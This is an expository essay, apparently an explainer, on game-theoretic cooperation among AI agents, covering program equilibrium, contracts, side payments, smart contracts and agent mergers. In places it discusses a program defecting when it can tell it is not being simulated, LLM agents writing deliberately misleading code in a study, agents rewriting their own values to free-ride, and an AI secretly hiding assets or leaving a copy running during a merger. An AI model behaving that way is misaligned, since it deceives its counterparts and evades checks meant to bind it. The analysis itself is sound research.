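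*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with probability *e*. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the resulting move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every run has probability *e* of cooperating outright, which ends the chain. Every earlier run then copies that cooperation, so both programs cooperate with certainty, however small *e* is. If *e* is 0.1, the chain is ten runs long on average, so the method needs a lot of computation when each run does.

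A program that always defects gets 3 if it catches the simulating program in its moment of unconditional trust, and 1 otherwise. Its expected payoff is

3*e* + 1(1 − *e*) = 1 + 2*e*.

A cooperator gets 2, so defecting gains nothing as long as *e* is at most one half. At *e* = 0.1, a defector gets 1.2.

Defecting some of the time doesn't help either. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *q*. The simulating program then cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*q*. In this game, a player gains 2 when the other cooperates and loses 1 when it cooperates itself, so the opponent's expected payoff is

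1 + 2[*e* + (1 − *e*)*q*] − *q* = 1 + 2*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*q*.

If *e* is below one half, this rises with *q*, and the best choice is to cooperate every time. The calculation assumes that the opponent behaves the same way in the simulation as in reality. A program that could tell simulation from reality would cooperate in the simulation and defect outside it.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose a repeated game ends after each round with probability *e*. Someone who always defects against tit for tat gets 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which averages 1 + 2*e* per round, exactly the expected payoff from always defecting against Oesterheld's program. Simulation therefore gives two strangers who will never meet again the same incentive to cooperate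 that future meetings give players in a repeated game.

AI systems from different developers may well use different methods, so it matters whether the methods work together. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld showed that his simulating program and the proof-searching program cooperate with each other. Both also cooperate with a third design that can prove "if I cooperate, so will the other". Copy-checking programs cooperate with none of these.

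PrudentBot is a stricter program. It is designed to exploit programs that cooperate with everyone, so it cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate and that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector with probability at least *θ*. The simulating program defects against an unconditional defector with probability 1 − *e*, so PrudentBot cooperates with it only if 1 − *e* is at least *θ*. If *e* is 0.1 and *θ* is 0.95, PrudentBot defects and the simulating program nearly always defects in return, even though each would cooperate with a copy of itself.

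### Many possible bargains

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome to aim for, but most situations offer many outcomes that are better for everyone than no deal. Tennenholtz proved that programs that read each other can sustain nearly all of them. Game theorists call this kind of result a *folk theorem*.

It relies on the idea of a player's guaranteed minimum, which is the best payoff the player can get when all the others do whatever hurts it most. With two players, A's minimum is

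*v*<sub>A</sub> = min<sub>*b*</sub> max<sub>*a*</sub> *u*<sub>A</sub>(*a*, *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the strategies of A and B, which may involve chance, and *u*<sub>A</sub> is A's utility. In the prisoner's dilemma, B hurts A most by defecting, and A's best reply then gets 1. So the minimum is 1 for each player.

The theorem states that if a combination of strategies gives every player at least its minimum, some program equilibrium produces it. To prove this, Tennenholtz extended the copy-checking program to any number of players. All players submit the same text, which lists each player's part in the chosen outcome and the punishment for each player if it deviates. When the programs run, they compare texts, and if all the texts match, each program plays its part. If one player's text is different, the others hold that player to its minimum, so the deviator gains nothing.

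Economists already had a similar theorem for repeated games. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) recounts that patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least its minimum. Programs that can read each other can do this without being patient or playing repeatedly.

For agents in this position, money is not essential in Wallace's sense. No player would accept less than its minimum in an economy with money, so suitable programs could support any outcome that money could. The agents don't need to keep accounts or remember anyone.

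But the theorem does not determine which outcome the agents will choose. Suppose A always cooperates and B cooperates with probability 0.6. A gets 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 on average, and B gets 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.4. Both get more than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, so this unequal deal is a program equilibrium, just like the deal that gives each player 2. B could raise its average payoff to as much as 2.5, which would leave A with exactly 1.

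If A submits a copy-checking program for the even deal and B submits one for the lopsided deal, the texts don't match and both get 1. If B can publish its program first and credibly refuse to change it, A does best to accept the lopsided deal and get 1.2. So reading each other's code removes the fear of being cheated, but the parties still have to agree on which deal to make, and they may race to commit first.

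### The circle without a token

Readable programs can also replace the token in the circle of three agents, where B supplies A, C supplies B and A supplies C, and each delivery costs the supplier 2 and is worth 5 to the recipient. Suppose each agent submits this program: if the other two programs are identical to this one, deliver to the agent that wants my product, and otherwise deliver nothing. If all three submit it, every agent delivers and receives, and each gets 3. If B submits anything else, A and C deliver nothing, so B gets 0 at best. The same is true for A and C, so no agent gains by switching, even if the three never meet again. A can count on B to reward it for supplying C because B's delivery depends directly on A's program.

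Agents can also cooperate by simulating each other, which doesn't require their programs to have identical texts. Each agent delivers outright with probability *e*. Otherwise, it simulates its customer and delivers only if that customer delivers to its own customer. C checks whether B will supply A, B checks whether A will supply C, and A checks whether C will supply B. If all three use this rule, they all deliver.

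If B refuses to deliver, it still receives C's product with probability *e*, which is worth 5*e* on average. This is no better than 3 if *e* is at most 0.6, so the chance of going on to another simulation must be at least 0.4. The token required the same threshold for the chance of another round. The thresholds match since in both cases C supplies B because B supplies A, and C has to learn about it either from the token B holds or by running B's code.

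A blank entry in a record of deliveries doesn't show whether B refused a request or never received one. By reading B's program, C can also check how B would respond to a request, even if nobody has ever made one.

Unlike money, this method requires all the agents in the circle to be identified and their programs to be available before anyone delivers. C can't simulate B without A's program, because B's program takes A's program as an input. A seller that accepts a token doesn't need to know anything about those it will later buy from, which is a large advantage when the circle has hundreds of members who don't know that they form one.

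Larger groups create a further problem for simulation. Each agent in the circle only needs to simulate one other. If agents have to simulate two, each run starts an average of 2(1 − *e*) new ones, and the number of runs can grow without end if *e* is below one half (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*).

Picking one agent at random to simulate does not always solve this. In one example, players 2 and 3 can each defect, and a defection becomes unprofitable only if both of the other players punish it. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect. Player 1 can't tell whether player 2 is the culprit or is punishing player 3 for a defection in an earlier simulation, so it doesn't know which of them to punish.

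Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers. The programs use it to agree on how deep the simulations go, and each simulation starts one or more steps nearer the end, so every program can simulate all the others and still finish. Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player strictly more than its minimum. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation alone cannot sustain every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. A group of AI systems could presumably arrange a shared source of random numbers, though they would have to set this up in advance as well.

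Whichever kind of program they use, the agents in the circle still have to settle who gets what. B could hold out for a deal in which it supplies A only half the time while the others always deliver. A would then get 0.5, B would get 4 and C would get 3. Programs can sustain this deal too, because each agent gets more than the 0 it could get by refusing. But it is a wasteful way to favour B, because A loses 2.5 and B gains only 1. If A could transfer something they both value, it could give B the same benefit while giving up less.

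### Language models that write and read programs

Until recently, people wrote all the programs in this field. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked whether language models could write and understand such programs.

The researchers first tested how well models could read the code of other programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public software library and asked twelve models to predict, from the code alone, whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. They then made the task harder by removing comments and strategy names, and finally by replacing every name in the code with meaningless text.

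OpenAI's o4-mini was the most accurate, with 88% correct when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when all names were meaningless. Mistral Small, a much smaller model, improved from 40% to 80% on the original code when prompted to reason step by step. The models were less accurate on programs that use chance, as Oesterheld's simulating program does.

These scores show that models of that generation could follow strategic code without relying on familiar names, and newer ones would probably do better. But an agent in a program game faces a harder task. The strategies in the library respond to past moves and don't read anyone's code, and the model had to predict how they would treat a very simple opponent rather than its own program.

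In the second experiment, two agents running the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, each agent described a strategy in words and then wrote it in Python. The two programs then played ten rounds of a game, with each program receiving the other's code as input. From the second stage on, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and see how earlier games had gone before writing its next program.

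The two games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid picking up coins in two colours. A player earns 1 point for picking up a coin of its own colour and loses 2 points whenever the opponent takes one. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents one of three goals. Some were told just to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped, including misleading code. GPT-4o then classified the strategies:

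- The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's tactics. They sometimes copied the opponent's logic and rarely tried to exploit it.
- The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they regularly used feints, meaning code that seemed designed mainly to mislead.
- The plain score-maximizers mixed defence and exploitation as the situation allowed.

In one match of the Coin Game, a deceptive agent wrote a program that tried each possible move, simulated the opponent's reply, and chose the move with the best score. The simulation was limited because the program assumed the opponent was greedy instead of running the opponent's code.

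Surprisingly, the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Agents of every type generally scored highest against cooperative agents, which lost only a moderate number of points to the other types.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated how a large population would change if types that score above average became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximizers took over completely. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable, and the starting mix determined which type won. Readable code therefore made cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma but did not ensure it.

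It is hard to say how much of the cooperation came from reading code, because each program played ten rounds and could reward or punish the other's moves without reading anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon turned to simple variants of tit for tat. Their programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. This may be partly because the model was by then reading the opponent's last program itself before writing its own. But the decline also suggests that code is most useful at the first meeting, before agents have a history to go on. A single-round version would be a better test of program equilibrium, though Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite one discouraging precedent, in which transparent agents that learned by trial and error did not settle on cooperation.

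### When each program sees only part of the other

Real agents often won't see each other's full code. An agent may be able to query a model but not see its parameters, or may know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to cover such cases.

In Duclaux and colleagues' model, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief is a list of the programs it might be facing, with a probability for each. It depends on the opponent's actual program, but different programs may produce similar or identical beliefs. The program adds up the probabilities of all the opponents with which it would cooperate if it could identify them, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold *α*, which they call its caution. Suppose a program's belief assigns a 70% probability to a proof-searching program, with which it would cooperate, and 30%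 to an unconditional defector. It will cooperate if *α* is 0.6 and defect if *α* is 0.8.

Partial information can be useless, however. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes (leaving aside random choices between programs) are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. For example, if B knows only how A's program answers a fixed list of test questions, A can substitute a program that gives the same answers and then defects in the real game. Even a large amount of information does not help unless it would reveal a plan to defect.

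To see what happens in between, they ran calculations with eight simple programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects and the proof-searching program. Each player scored 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 3 and a lone cooperator −1. With full transparency, some equilibria had full cooperation, some had partial cooperation and some had none. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players chose the proof-searching program with a probability of at least 1/9, and no other program appeared in all of these equilibria. When they let successful programs spread through simulated populations, every population ended up fully cooperative.

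They then varied transparency, the share of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity that a program's information removes, from 0 (no information) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity). They lowered it by making programs with similar behavior hard to tell apart or, in a second version, programs with similar code.

Cooperation did not rise gradually. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more information:

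| Caution | Transparency needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 with information about behaviour, 0.07 with information about code |
| 0.8 | 0.48 with information about behaviour |
| 1 | 1 with either kind |

Below these levels, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection, although in a few narrow ranges they cycled without settling. An agent that requires certainty therefore needs to see everything, while one that accepts some risk can cooperate with quite vague information. But a program that acts on a belief can be exploited, because its actual opponent may be one of the programs it thought unlikely.

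The exact thresholds probably have little bearing on real AI systems, since they depend on these eight programs and on the rule each program uses to act on its belief. Some outcomes also depend on how long a proof must be to show that another program's search will fail, which is an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption about that problem, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always helps, since it makes cheating easier to detect but also changes how the programs behave.

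## Binding contracts and the payments inside them

An agent that cannot show its code, or whose code nobody else could interpret, may still be able to sign a contract that an outside party enforces. Contracts between people usually oblige the parties to act in certain ways and set out who pays whom. Arguments about AI systems often fail to distinguish obligations from payments, although an agent can accept either one without the other.

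A contract needs no payments when its obligations already leave every party better off. This is why the three agents in the circle could rely on obligations alone, as could two players in a prisoner's dilemma.

### When one party would lose

Suppose A wants B to run a project and would give as much as 10 hours of computing time to have it done. Running it would leave B worse off by the equivalent of 4 hours. Together they could gain 6 hours, but B will refuse to sign a contract that only obliges it to run the project, however good the enforcement is, because B would bear the loss and get nothing in return.

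The simplest solution is a *side payment*, a transfer that makes the deal acceptable to both agents. Any transfer between 4 and 10 hours works. At 7 hours, each agent ends up 3 hours better off.

A could instead offer to do something for B in return. If that task costs A 3 and is worth 7 to B, a contract covering both tasks gives A 10 − 3 = 7 and B 7 − 4 = 3. This is barter guaranteed by a contract, and it requires A to have something that B in particular wants.

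Sometimes the only concession A can offer is too big. Suppose A gains 10 if B runs a project, and B loses 4 by running it. A would lose 12 by granting the concession, B would gain 20 from it, and it can't be divided. Granting it outright in return for the project would leave A 2 worse off. The contract could instead give B a 50% chance of the concession for running the project. On average, A then gains 10 − 6 = 4 and B gains 10 − 4 = 6. A lottery can reduce the average size of a concession in this way, but it can't compensate B unless B wants something it could win.

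Side payments are more flexible because they can be of any size. How well they work depends on *transferable utility*, the condition that one agent can pass value to another at a fixed rate. Suppose A pays in storage space, and each unit it hands over lowers A's utility by 1 and raises B's by *r*. A must hand over at least 4/*r* units to make up for B's loss of 4 and will hand over at most 10, so the deal is possible only if *r* is at least 0.4.

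### Has the computing time become money?

If A gives B hours of computing time in a trade, whether the hours are money depends on why B accepts them. If B plans to use them, the two agents are bartering. If B already has all the computing time it needs and accepts the hours because C will take them in exchange for something else, they are money. One test is whether B would still agree to the trade if it knew that nobody would accept the hours from it.

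A good that nearly every agent wants can easily take on this second role, because B can be fairly sure of finding another agent who will accept it. But an hour of computing time is lost if nobody uses it, so B would probably prefer a claim on future hours, and that claim is worth something only if the issuer honours it.

Agents that can write a single contract covering everyone may be able to avoid this. If B wants something from C, and C wants something from A, the contract can oblige A to supply C and C to supply B. B then gets its compensation directly in the form it wants. The agents might still value each concession in hours to compare them, which would make the hour a unit of account even though no hours were traded.

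But when B signs the contract, it has to know what it wants and who can supply it. If B expects to have needs it can't yet specify, or to deal with agents that aren't there to sign, it would rather have something it can spend later. This seems to me the best reason to expect payments to survive among agents that are very good at making binding commitments.

### What a promise of payment can change

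*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to get language models to cooperate, gives a small example of the effect of a promised payment. A and B each have two actions. In the table, A's payoff comes first, and the last row shows what happens if B has promised to pay A 5 for taking its first action.

| | B takes its first action | B takes its second action |
|---|---|---|
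| A takes its second action | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| A takes its first action, no promise | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |
| A takes its first action, promise of 5 | 5, 5 | 5, −5 |

Without the promise, A takes its second action, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. With the promise, A gets 5 from its first action, so it switches. B then does best to take its own first action, which leaves it with 5. The total payoff rises from 1 to 10.

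Programs that read each other could not achieve this without a payment. A can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by always taking its second action, and no outcome of the original game gives it more, so B has nothing to offer in return for A's first action. Readable code only helps agents reach outcomes that are already in the game, so they need the payment to add a new one.

### Why one-sided promises can fail

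Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain freely will pay each other to take account of the side effects of their actions. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, working paper 2000, journal version 2005) showed that this can fail even when everyone is fully informed, contracts cost nothing and promises are binding.

In the main example, two agents can each contribute one unit to a shared project. The first unit is worth 4 to each agent and the second is worth 3. Contributing a unit costs 5. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one does, it gets −1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so without payments neither contributes.

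Before choosing, each agent can publicly promise payments that depend on what both agents do. Each promise binds the agent that makes it and doesn't need the other's agreement. Suppose each promises to pay 2 if the other contributes. When both contribute, the payments cancel out and each gets 2. If one stops contributing, it gets 4 from the project but still owes the other 2, so it also ends up with 2. Neither gains by stopping, so the promises appear to solve the problem.

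But A has a better promise available. While B's promise stands, A can promise B 1.1 for every unit that *either* of them contributes, including A's own. The payoffs become:

| | B contributes | B doesn't contribute |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| A doesn't contribute | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

A has deliberately made contributing unattractive for itself, so it won't contribute no matter what B does. B can see this and contributes alone, because 0.1 is better than 0. A gets 2.9 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

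B could do the same to A. Each agent can secure nearly 3 by promising to return whatever the other pays it and then adding a promise of its own. A stable pair of definite promises would therefore have to give each agent about 3, or 6 in total, but the project can yield at most 4. Jackson and Wilkie find that the only equilibria in this example involve choosing promises at random and are inefficient.

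The option to promise payments can even do harm. In another example, two agents can settle on an outcome that gives each 2 without payments. But each could use payments to bring about an outcome that gives it 3 and the other almost nothing, so the first outcome is no longer stable once they can promise payments. The results are less discouraging with three or more players.

### Contracts that everyone must accept

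Requiring consent can solve this problem. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proposes a model in which one agent offers a contract and any other agent can veto it. The contract specifies payments that depend on the agents' actions and always sum to zero. Every agent remains free to choose any action.

In one example, two players face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. A contract then makes any defector pay the other player 1.5, so a lone defector and a lone cooperator both end up with −1.5. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, so both accept the contract and get −1 instead of −2.

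Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the proposer has a wide enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium that doesn't rest on empty threats achieves the highest possible total payoff. (Haupt and colleagues published a journal version of this work in 2024.) The proof depends on how much the proposer can keep. The others will accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than having none, so the proposer gets

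highest possible total − what the others would get without a contract.

The second term is fixed, so the proposer wants the total to be as high as possible. In Jackson and Wilkie's example, A could propose that both agents contribute and that B pay A 2, with heavy penalties for not contributing. A would get 4, and B would get 0, which is what B gets with no contract. A can't do this with one-sided promises, because they can't oblige B to pay. A therefore does better under them by taking nearly 3 out of a smaller total.

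The veto makes the outcome efficient, but the proposer gets all the gains, which Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge is unfair in many settings. This outcome also depends on the proposer knowing what the others would get without a contract. A proposer that guesses wrong may ask for too much and be vetoed. According to Tewolde and colleagues, later work on side payments, including *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) by Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, either requires players to accept a contract before it takes effect or has them commit to payments in increments.

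Christoffersen and colleagues also trained AI agents to use contracts. One of their test environments was Cleanup, a simulated world where agents earn reward by eating apples. The apples grow only if an agent cleans a polluted river, but cleaning earns no reward, so selfish agents leave it to others.

They point out that two earlier approaches can't fix this. In one, agents could bind themselves to actions but couldn't pay each other, so no agent would sign a contract to clean the river while the others ate. Agents might agree to take turns, but the designer would have to program "clean the river" as an action agents can promise, whereas a payment only requires a count of the squares cleaned. In the other, agents could give each other reward but couldn't commit to doing so. These gifts don't change the equilibria, because a selfish agent has no reason to pay once the work is done.

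With contracts, one agent can offer another a fixed reward for each square it cleans. Both gain if the extra apples are worth more than the payments. After the same amount of training, agents using a training method designed for contracts did about as well as, or better than, a single controller directing all of them. However, the simulation enforced every contract automatically by changing the agents' rewards, so no agent could break one. It also had information about what each agent had done, which a real enforcer would have to gather.

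### Language models with records, mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with several alternatives by having six language models play four games. They told each model to maximize its own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without.

One game was the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 3, 1 and 0, as before. The others were:

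- **The traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If they choose the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. Both would like to settle on 5, but each gains by undercutting the other slightly, which leads them down to 2.
- **The trust game.** One player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does, but a player that receives the investment and keeps the returns gets 20.
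- **The public goods game.** Three players each decide whether to put 1 into a pot, which grows by half before the game divides it equally among them.

The models first played each game once with no help. They then played with each of these mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round. In the simple version, each sees its partner's last three rounds. In the fuller version, it also sees what its partner's earlier partners had done, and so on.
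- **A mediator.** Players can hand their choice to a mediator, which follows a published plan that depends on how many of them do so.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on their actions.

For mediators and contracts, each model wrote a proposal, the models voted, and each then decided whether to accept the winning proposal. Every combination of models played three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in all.

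The table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The figures for individual games are average payoffs rescaled in the same way.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% | 23% |
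| Reputation, simple | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% | 59% |
| Mediator | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 80% |

Most of the lead for contracts comes from the public goods game. They barely beat a mediator in the prisoner's dilemma, and in the trust game both the mediator and repetition did slightly better than contracts.

The poor results for reputation are surprising, because Tewolde and colleagues prove that the fuller version can in theory support full cooperation, as the other mechanisms can. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Extra information made the results worse, perhaps because the models handled long histories badly. Like the students who had a record but no tokens, the models cooperated much less than their information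 allowed. But this comparison included no tokens, so it can't show whether tokens would have helped the models.

Results also differed widely between models. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning received 114% of the gain it would have got from full cooperation, because other models paid it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received only 56%. In the public goods game, Claude's average payoff was about 0.85, less than the 1 that each player gets when nobody contributes, although it varied a lot between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A contract can therefore raise the total payoff while leaving a signatory that misjudges the terms worse off.

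Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if users kept switching to better-performing models. All the models began equally common, and those with higher scores became more common over 1,000 steps. With no mechanism, this drove out the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, and the share of the possible gain fell from 7% to 2%. It rose to 99% with repetition, 100% with a mediator and 99.9% with contracts. They could not run this test for reputation, because partners change every round under that mechanism.

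Much of the original gap between mediators and contracts came from GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to let the mediator choose for them even when doing so would have benefited them. More capable models might do well with either mechanism from the start. But the simulation only changed how common each model was and didn't let any model learn new ways to exploit the others.

The contracts consisted of payments. They moved points from one player to another depending on what each did, without binding anyone to an action, so these results don't show that contracts work better than money. The mediator is closer to commitment without payment, and after selection it did as well as the contracts.

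The four games are also a weak test of what payments add. In all of them, everyone gains from mutual cooperation, so no player needs compensation to agree to it. In the project that costs B 4, by contrast, a mediator that couldn't make transfers couldn't persuade B to take part. The experiment also didn't test whether models need a currency. The players paid each other in points, which each was already trying to maximize, so nobody accepted points in order to pass them on. Tewolde and colleagues note that real transfers are often harder because the recipient may not value a thing as much as its owner does.

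### Commitments that work by locking up funds

In these experiments, the software running the game enforced the contracts. AI systems that trade over the internet would need another enforcer. One existing candidate is the *smart contract*, which *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes as a program on a blockchain that can hold its own balance and send funds automatically when someone calls its functions. Once it is running, even its creator generally can't alter it.

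Deposits in a smart contract can commit players to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. In one example, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player deposits an amount *s*, which the contract returns if the player cooperates and gives to the other player if not. Against a cooperator, a player now gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *s* by defecting. Against a defector, it gets *s* by cooperating and 1 by defecting, because the two lost deposits cancel out. If *s* is more than 1, cooperating is better in both cases.

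Each player only has to read the contract, which may be a few dozen lines long, and check that the deposits are there. This is much easier than predicting what a neural network will do, and it doesn't require understanding the other player's code.

But this kind of commitment depends on money or something like it. A deposit deters cheating only if its owner values it, and the contract has to be able to hold and transfer it. The deposit must also be larger than what the owner could gain by cheating, and the owner can't use it for anything else while it is locked up. An agent with few assets therefore can't make a large promise credible in this way, even if it intends to keep it.

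A smart contract also can't detect whether B ran A's project. It needs an *oracle*, a service that supplies facts from outside the blockchain, and anyone who can corrupt the oracle can redirect the deposit. Mistakes are also hard to undo. Marino and Juels, who mainly worry about the harm AI agents could do with such tools, cite an agent that tipped someone $450,000 in tokens instead of the intended $100. Issuers of some stablecoins can freeze or confiscate funds, which would help here, but then both parties have to trust the issuer.

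### Goods that everyone shares

Payments between pairs of agents work badly when the benefits of an action are spread over a large group. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, gives an example set in the far future. A million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. Each person values simulations of themselves 1,000 times as much as the same amount of the shared good, and doesn't care about simulations of anyone else.

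If everyone makes simulations, each person gets 1 unit of value. If everyone makes the shared good instead, each gets

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000.

No deal between two people comes close to this. If B switches, A gains 0.001 and B loses 0.999, so A wouldn't pay enough to cover B's loss. If both switch, each ends up with 0.002 instead of 1. Switching together benefits a group only if it has at least 1,001 members. Two owners could still adjust their galaxies to suit each other's tastes, but Forethought notes that this would at most double what each of them gets.

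A joint contract could achieve the larger gain without compensating anyone, because all million people are better off when it takes effect. Like the contract in the circle, it could oblige each person to switch only if everyone else signs. But one refusal, even an irrational one, would leave all of them with nothing.

A lower threshold makes the contract less fragile but gives people a reason not to sign. In Forethought's model, 1,000 people value the shared good 1% as much as their own projects, and each signatory pays $1 if at least 900 people sign. If exactly 900 sign, the good is worth 0.01 × $900 = $9 to each person, so signatories gain $8 after paying, while everyone else gains $9. When everyone follows the same strategy, each person signs with about 89.5% probability, and the contract takes effect only about a third of the time.

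Larger groups can do better or worse, depending on how much they value the good. With 100 million people who value it at 0.1%, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it at 0.001%, the contract succeeds only 0.001% of the time, even though each person would get $900 of value for $1.

More predictable agents might make unanimous contracts practical, because an organiser could work out in advance who would accept. But Forethought points out that agents able to modify themselves could free-ride in a new way, by ceasing to care about the shared good before the organiser draws up the contract. The organiser would then leave such an agent out, and the others would fund what it originally wanted. If every agent did this, nobody would fund the good. The organiser could commit beforehand to including anyone who had ever cared about the good, but the agents might then race to change themselves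 before it did.

For these reasons, Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts will be enough and prefers governments that can tax people to pay for shared goods. I think this only partly weakens the case for joint commitments, because small groups face much less of the problem. The three language models in the public goods game achieved 88% of the possible gain with contracts that covered all three at once. A few dozen powerful AI systems would be closer in number to those three models than to a million galaxy owners.

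### Promises not to attack

An agreement not to attack raises similar problems. Suppose ten AI systems each spend 3 units on weapons that work against any of the others. If only two of them promise not to attack each other, neither saves anything, because each still needs its weapons against the other eight. If all ten make a binding promise and can check that the others have disarmed, each saves 3 units, so none needs to be paid to join.

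A could pay C to disarm for A's own safety. But this would make the other eight safer too, so each would prefer to let A pay. Paying agents to disarm would also reward them for becoming dangerous, because an agent with no weapons would receive nothing. A joint pact that gave no credit for weapons built after negotiations began would reduce this incentive, though the agents would have to agree on a starting date and find out what weapons each had then.

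Payments may still be necessary if the agents are very unequal. Suppose one of the ten could gain 5 by attacking the others but would save only 3 by disarming. It would refuse a pact that treated everyone alike, and the others would have to offer it something worth at least 2 more. They could give it money, territory or computing time, or promise it more influence over what the group does next.

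## Merging agents into one with a combined goal

An agent that wants influence over what a group does next could ask the others to build its goals into a new agent that makes all the group's decisions. This is the merger that Dai proposed in 2008. For two AIs, A and B, it would go roughly like this:

1. They bargain over how much each one's goals will count. The numbers they settle on are the *merger weights*.
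2. They design a successor that maximizes the weighted sum of their utility functions.
3. They build it in a place that both can watch, so that each can check that it runs the agreed design.
4. They hand over everything they own and know to the successor and shut themselves down.

Tim Freeman, who wrote on the same mailing list, suggested that agents could also use supervised construction to prove what code they run. A can rebuild itself from scratch while B watches, then give its assets to the new version. If B does the same, the two stay separate but know each other's code, so they can cooperate as Tennenholtz's programs do. Merging and proving one's code therefore need much the same technology and seem to make the same agreements possible.

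Two players can merge by using a version of the copy-checking program that one machine runs for both of them. Suppose a trusted workshop takes a program from each player in a prisoner's dilemma and builds one machine for each distinct text. Each player may then hand its move to the machine that runs its program. A and B submit identical programs, which cooperate if both players have handed their moves to the machine running them and otherwise defect. A single machine then plays both moves, and each player gets 2 under the payoffs used earlier. If B submits a different text or keeps its move, the machine that plays for A defects and B gets at most 1.

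The riskiest moment in a real merger is the transfer of assets. If A hands over its assets and B does not, B might still benefit from a successor that gives weight to B's goals. The two AIs can prevent this by designing the successor to pursue the combined goal only when it has both sets of assets. If only one AI transfers its assets, the successor acts exactly as that AI would have, so A risks little by going first. But this doesn't help if B hands over most of its assets and hides the rest, or leaves a secret copy of itself running.

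### One check in place of many

When A and B trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcement at every deal. Let *k* be that cost, *n* the number of deals they expect to make, and *M* the cost of negotiating, building and checking a successor. Merging is then cheaper if

*M* < *nk*.

If a merger takes as many resources as 200 contracts, it is worthwhile only for two AIs that expect to make more than 200 deals with each other. Agents that deal with many partners, but rarely with the same one twice, would therefore have less reason to merge with any of them.

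The inequality understates the case for merging in one way, because it leaves out deals that never happen. Suppose A could do something that would leave it worse off by 2 and B better off by 2.5. If a contract would use up 1, they won't make the deal, since their combined gain is only 0.5. A successor that counted their goals equally on those scales would do it, along with every other favour too small to justify a contract.

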